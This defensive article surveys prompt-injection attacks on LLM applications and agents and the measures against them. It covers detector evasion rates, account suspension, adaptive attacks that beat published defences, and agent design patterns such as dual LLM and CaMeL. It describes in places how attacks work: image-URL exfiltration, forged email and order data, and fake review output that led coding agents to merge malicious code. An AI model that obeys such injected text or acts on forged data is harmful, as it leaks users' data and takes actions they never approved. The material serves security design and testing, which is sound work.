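Capitella thinks an application should have prompt-injection detectors but not depend on them. On Practical AI he guessed that detection would stop "80% of the attacks, maybe". If each attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of getting past the detector, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 49 per cent after three attempts and 89 per cent after ten.

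That calculation counts getting past the detector as success, but the hostile text must then also work on the model. If it did so as often as in the webmail test, each attempt would have a 6.3 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success would be 18 per cent after three attempts and 48 per cent after ten.

The assumption that attempts are independent is the more doubtful one. A blocked email will probably be blocked again if the attacker resends it unchanged, but an attacker who learns from each failure will improve. Against Opus 4.5, the overall chance of success rose more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts, but it still rose a lot.

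### Suspending the attacker

So Capitella wants the application to stop the attempts. He said that without monitoring and automatic responses, "you're really doing nothing". The application should count how often a user sets off an input or output check and suspend the account when the count reaches a threshold, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. It should also alert the company's security staff, whose usual logs show network traffic but nothing about prompts. The application can report, for example, that one user has triggered four input checks within a minute.

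"Maybe the third time the user is going to be lucky," he said, "but don't allow them to get to the third time." The choice of threshold matters because false alarms also count towards it. The table combines his 80 per cent guess with Azure's false-alarm rate in the Spikee test, on the assumption that every attempt and every false alarm is independent.

| Blocked attempts before suspension | Chance that an attacker gets past the detector first | Chance of suspending an innocent user who submits ten documents |
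|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 76% |
| 2 | 36% | 39% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 4 | 59% | 3% |

None of the rows shows a good result. At the AWS false-alarm rate, suspending users after two alarms would affect only 4 per cent of innocent users, so the policy depends on a detector that rarely raises false alarms. False alarms also tend to fall on the same people. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that highly sensitive guardrails often misclassified harmless requests, particularly for code review, so a programmer could trigger several false alarms in a morning. Capitella acknowledged that a burst of alarms might mean the checks were at fault, in which case the company should investigate before its users leave. A temporary restriction or a slower response would also harm an innocent user less than a closed account.

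The limit applies to each account, and an attacker can open more. If each account is suspended after two blocked attempts, an attacker with five accounts again has ten attempts and the 89 per cent chance. Charging for accounts or verifying who opens them makes this harder. An application used only by an employer's staff is much less exposed than a free public chatbot.

Indirect injection is harder to stop this way. In the webmail example, the attacker has no account to suspend, and the alarm goes off when the victim asks for a summary. A simple lockout would punish the victim, and an attacker could lock somebody out of the summariser by sending a few obviously hostile emails. The application could count alarms against the sender instead, and Capitella recommends checking an email's domain and the source of a web page. But an attacker can change addresses, and a page on a reputable site may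 contain a stranger's text. WithSecure's attack through a pull request, for example, took place entirely on GitHub.

### Attacks that adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published much stronger evidence for Capitella's pessimism about detectors. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and other methods that revise an attack according to its results, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

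Four of the 12 defences were detectors. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard. PIGuard is the later name of InjecGuard, which had caught everything in Spikee's test. Nasr and colleagues also tested the defence of putting markers around text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against it, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. An adaptive search might also raise the zero that Reversec recorded for o1-mini.

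People did even better than the automated search. On the subset of tests used to compare them, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues also found that automated judges of success could be unreliable, and they checked every successful attack by hand. A Spikee user who relies on an LLM judge should probably do the same, at least for the results that go into a client's report.

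The study gave attackers two advantages they may not have in practice. It allowed them a great deal of computing power, because it was designed to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. In the automated attacks on detectors, the attacker also learned the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Capitella's suspensions are meant to cut off this feedback. Nasr and colleagues did not test suspensions, so the 90 per cent figures do not show how often an attacker would succeed with two attempts per account. However, an attacker can practise on a copy of a publicly available detector without alerting anyone, then use the finished attack once.

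Nasr and colleagues concluded that detectors are "useful—but limited", because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks. Capitella had published almost the same position nine months earlier. Nasr and colleagues also explain why better filtering is so difficult. Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine workplace instructions, with nothing obviously harmful in them and no open instruction to ignore the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many genuine workplace instructions, and on the Azure figures more than 99 per cent of a detector's alerts could already be false.

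## Designing applications to limit the damage

Filters have to recognise an attack to stop it, and attackers can keep rewriting their prompts. Capitella therefore mainly advises developers to restrict what a hijacked model can do in their application. In 2023, WithSecure Labs told developers to assume that attackers would eventually succeed in injecting prompts, and to concentrate on limiting the consequences.

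### Tools that check for themselves

The bookshop's refund tool paid any refund the model submitted. WithSecure Labs recommended that the tool itself check whether the order qualifies for a refund and whether the amount is right. With those checks, the forged order list doesn't get the customer a refund, because the tool finds that the shop has already delivered *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The tool that lists orders doesn't need to let the model choose the customer. The application can take the customer's ID from the login session, or reject any ID that doesn't match it.

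These checks are ordinary code, so no wording in a prompt can change their result. They work because the shop has a rule for refunds and a database with the facts. An email tool has neither, since a mail server's records don't show whether the user wanted to send a bank code to a stranger. The login session is also less useful against indirect injection, because it belongs to the victim. If malicious instructions in a book review caused the assistant to refund an overdue order that the customer still wanted, the refund would pass every check.

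### Why he starts with outputs

Capitella later put the controls he recommended to clients into a one-page diagram, WithSecure's *LLM Applications Security Canvas*. The model is in the middle, surrounded by checks on inputs and outputs, limits on what its tools can do, and human approval for every sensitive action. The first rule is to treat the model as untrusted. The version in Capitella's November 2024 slides had three rules, and version 2.3 has a fourth, which is to suspend users who keep setting off the checks.

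Capitella told Practical AI that output checks matter most, because the output is what the application shows to a user or turns into an action. His example is the image trick he tried on Gemini and used on the Workout Planner, in which the browser sends private data to the attacker in an image's web address.

An input filter would have to recognise every possible way of asking for such an image to stop this. It is easier to check the output, where a few lines of code can find the image's address and compare its domain with a list of permitted ones. WithSecure recommends blocking links, images and JavaScript unless they pass such a check. It also recommends a Content Security Policy, which lists the sources from which a browser may load a website's content. The browser can then refuse to fetch the image even if the output check misses it.

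Output checks are much weaker against plain language. Capitella conceded that an attacker could still get the model to add a short message telling the user to send money somewhere. The fake upgrade notice in his Gemini attack was a message of this type.

Many of the input checks are equally simple. An application can limit the length of a request or reject unexpected languages and characters. Capitella said the biggest mistake he saw was believing that every security problem in an LLM application needs another model to solve it.

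### Patterns that restrict the agent

In the same interview, Capitella recalled writing software for a call centre whose human operators could only follow predefined workflows. He suggested holding an LLM to a similar decision tree. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that restrict agents in a similar way. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

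Reversec published Capitella's guide to the six patterns, *Design Patterns to Secure LLM Agents In Action*, on 14 August 2025. He wrote a small application to demonstrate each pattern. Reversec Labs' code repository, *Secure LLM Agent Design Patterns*, describes the applications as minimal demonstrations for educational use. The patterns come from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who credit the dual LLM pattern to Simon Willison.

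The action selector is the most restrictive design. The model receives the user's request and picks an action from the developer's list. It never receives the result, and the user never sees any text the model writes. In Capitella's demonstration, the model also can't choose the details of the action. A hostile email has no effect because it never reaches the model, and a hostile user can only trigger something on the list. The model may still pick the wrong action, so every action on the list must be safe for that user to trigger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also allow actions with blanks for the model to fill in. These actions need the same checks as the refund tool.

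Context minimisation suits an application that has to write an answer. Capitella's example is a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine from its leaflet. A user might ask about side effects and add an order to say that the drug cures everything. One model reads the question and returns only the number of the relevant section. The software then discards the question and gives that section to a second model to summarise, so the second model never receives the order and cannot obey it.

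The user can still influence which section the first model chooses, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that it might leave out the reasons not to take the drug. The pattern also depends on passing very little between the two models. In their medical diagnosis chatbot, a free-text summary of the patient's symptoms could carry an injection to the second model, so they suggest discarding the summary or forcing it into a fixed format. The leaflet design offers no protection if the leaflet itself contains an injection, because the second model receives the leaflet as trusted input.

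### The calendar and the plan

An assistant for email and calendars has to read text from strangers and then act. In plan-then-execute, the model decides on its actions before it reads any of that text. Capitella's example is a user who asks the assistant to send John a summary of their calendar. The model sees only this request and writes a plan:

1. Read the calendar.
2. Send an email to John, with the body left blank for now.

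An ordinary program, the orchestrator, then carries out the plan. It reads the calendar and gives the contents to the model, which writes the email. Suppose one event is an invitation from an attacker, with instructions to send everything to a different address. The model may follow them and output a request to email the attacker. The orchestrator compares the request with the plan, finds that the recipient has changed, and stops. It would also stop the model from using a tool that was not in the plan.

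However, the orchestrator has nothing to compare the email's body with. The attacker can make the model invent a meeting, leave one out or add a link to a fraudulent website, and John will receive the email from somebody he trusts. The attacker can also prevent the email from being sent, because Capitella's code halts the task if there is an attempt to change the recipient.

The choice of recipient is protected only if the user has named one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a request to tell the user's "regular collaborators" about a holiday. The assistant has to identify them from the calendar or mailbox, so the plan must leave the recipients blank as well. In another of their examples, the user asks for a reply to an email that the attacker wrote. The reply goes to the recipient specified in the plan, but instructions in the attacker's email could make the assistant look for confidential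 information and hide it in the reply as invisible characters.

Fixing the list of tools may not be enough either. The same paper describes a file assistant that commits to two harmless commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### Reading untrusted text in isolation

The map-reduce pattern handles a batch of documents. In Capitella's CV screener, a separate model call reads each CV and returns a few facts in JSON. Software checks the JSON against a strict template and discards the CV if the JSON does not fit. Another model compares the candidates using only the data that passed. One applicant therefore can't tell the screener to reject the others, as long as the template has no free-text field that could carry the instruction.

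An applicant can still lie about themselves. Suppose someone with two years of experience hides white text in a CV telling the model to report 20. If the template requires a whole number, 20 passes, because validation checks whether a value has the right form, not whether it is true. Capitella is therefore wrong to write that strict validation will defeat even this kind of manipulation.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this weakness, since an applicant could also improve their ranking by submitting a good-looking CV. But a recruiter can see an ordinary lie on the page and ask about it at the interview, whereas hidden text makes the screener report experience that the visible CV does not mention. The paper suggests that showing the user the source of each answer could help, and it probably would in this case.

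The dual LLM is a more general version of the same idea. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. When it needs something from an email, it sends a request to a quarantined model, which can read the email but has no tools. The software stores the answer in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can then use a tool to send the variable's contents to somebody without reading them.

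Instructions in the email therefore never reach the model that chooses the tools. But the attacker can still control the contents of the variable. If the privileged model has the sender's preferred address extracted from the email and uses it as a recipient, the attacker can put their own address there. A reply drafted by the quarantined model may also contain false instructions for the user's colleagues, or a new injection for their AI assistants.

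### Tracking where data came from

In code-then-execute, the model writes a program before the application reads any untrusted data. The program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle more complicated tasks than a fixed list of steps. It can also call quarantined models to process text. An injection can't rewrite the program, but it can corrupt the data passing through it.

Capitella describes a program that joins a confidential calendar entry to an email from an attacker and gives both to one model. Instructions in the email could make the model include the confidential entry in its answer. In the second version of his demonstration, each piece of text therefore has a label recording its source. When the program joins two pieces, the result has both labels. If the program gives the quarantined model text from more than one untrusted source, the model rejects it and the program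 stops. A simple print function can still accept mixed text because it contains no model that an attacker could mislead.

He describes this as a rudimentary version of CaMeL, a system Google researchers proposed in 2025. CaMeL attaches security policies to data and tools, and checks them before each action. It could stop an application from sending a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's email, which the dual LLM alone cannot do.

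Labels solve only part of the problem in the calendar example, because they show where text came from but give the system no way to check whether it is true. A policy could forbid the assistant to put text from an outsider's invitation in the email to John, but then the summary would omit genuine meetings with outsiders. If the policy allows such text, the summary can also include a false meeting.

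### False data in a correct plan

Attackers can exploit this gap without giving the agent any instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) disguised untrusted data as trusted data. For example, an attacker can write an email whose body imitates the end of one message and the start of another from Alice. The mail program treats all of this as one email, but the model may interpret it as two, with the second sent by Alice.

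Choi and colleagues present this as a new category of attack, but Capitella had used the same principle when he forged the bookshop's order list in 2023. He typed the forgery himself and copied the format exactly. Choi and colleagues extended the principle by planting forged data in third-party content, and they found that an approximate copy of the format was often enough. GPT-5.2 accepted forged data in 38.8 per cent of tests even when they used dollar signs in place of the real format's quotation marks.

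They also attacked three current coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The attacker submitted malicious code to a project with a description that imitated a code review tool's output and showed a harmless change. The agents acted as if they had already read the code and moved to merge it. Keeping tool results separate from the user's message does not help here, because the forgery arrives inside a genuine tool result.

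To compare defences, Choi and colleagues ran 108 data injection attacks against an agent using GPT-5.2 in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions in inputs | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks that actions match the user's request | 45.4% |
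| IsolateGPT | Plan-then-execute | 40.7% |
| Randomisation | Adds unpredictable codes to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Dual LLM | 25.0% |
| CaMeL Normal | Tracks data and applies policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool use by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL Strict | Also tracks indirect influence, such as data deciding which step runs next | 0% |

Plan-then-execute stopped only nine more attacks than no added defence, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The pattern's guarantee still holds, because the agent follows its plan and the guarantee does not cover whether the data it uses comes from an attacker. The 40.7 per cent figure comes from IsolateGPT, so it does not measure Capitella's demonstration. In his calendar example, forged data could not have changed the recipient, because the user had named John before the assistant read anything.

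Without any added defence, only 0.2 per cent of 935 ordinary instruction-injection attacks from an existing benchmark succeeded against the same agent. Those attacks did not adapt to the model, but the difference from 49.1 per cent is still large. A developer who tests only for injected instructions could easily conclude that the agent is secure.

CaMeL Strict stopped every attack, but without attacks it completed only 36.5 per cent of its tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent for the unprotected agent. Randomisation and Progent kept the completion rate above 80 per cent but let through more than a fifth of the attacks. CaMeL Normal had a bug that removed the labels when the quarantined model extracted data, so its result reflects this implementation more than the design. The bug also shows that a design's security guarantee holds only if the software implements it correctly.

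Capitella's advice from 2023 also applies here. The merge tool could keep its own record of whether the agent had fetched the real code, and refuse to merge if it had not. A tool that runs commands from a project's maintainer could look up the comment's author on GitHub. Neither tool would have to rely on the model's reading of the transcript. An attacker could still fool an agent that did review the code, but would have to hide the malicious part in the code itself.

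### Asking the user first

On the canvas, a person has to approve every sensitive action. The three coding agents asked for approval before running commands, but they also showed the user reasoning based on the forged data. In one attack, the agent explained that a maintainer had posted a fix, when the comment came from the attacker. Choi and colleagues argue that users would probably approve. They did not test this, but someone who reads only the agent's explanation has no reason to object.

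Automatic warnings may not help reviewers much. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a human but gave the correct reason for only one. In the other 13 cases, the reviewer would have started by looking in the wrong place.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that when requests for approval are frequent, tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. They add that checking an email is harder through a voice assistant than on a screen, and that even a careful user will miss data hidden in invisible characters. Capitella recommends asking only about high-stakes actions, grouping requests and giving a clear summary of each. Grouping reduces interruptions but also makes it easier to approve actions without reading them all.

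The orchestrator should produce the summary because an attacker may already have manipulated the model. The orchestrator can show the real recipient and full text of an email, or a command and the account that supplied it. A user can then catch an unfamiliar address even if the model's explanation is convincing.

### What general agents would have to give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. The more an agent has to decide after reading untrusted text, the less a developer can fix in advance. Their safest design for a coding agent replaces outside documentation with a strict list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to get through, but the agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*,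 the security company Sophos describes pilot projects that failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful.

Browser agents are especially difficult to protect because they can't plan which button to press on a page they haven't seen, and the page's text influences their choice. Choi and colleagues exploited this in Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. They placed an imitation button in content that any user could post and gave it the same identifying number as a real button elsewhere on the page, so the agent pressed a different button from the one it intended. Random identifiers reduced the attack's success rate to zero in tests on six models, unless the attacker guessed the identifier correctly. This fixes a specific weakness, but the agent still has to rely on much of what it reads.

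Capitella accepts that open-ended agents are much harder to secure, but he would still like to have them. On Practical AI he called autonomous agents the unfulfilled promise of LLMs. He gave the example of an agent that is shopping for gaming computer parts when a hostile page directs it to fetch a login code from the user's mailbox. None of the six patterns fits that task well, because the agent has to compare products and respond to whatever the shops display. But it does not need the mailbox, so the user could run it in a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the shop, with a spending limit that the agent cannot change. A hijacked agent might then order the wrong parts, but it could not read the user's email.
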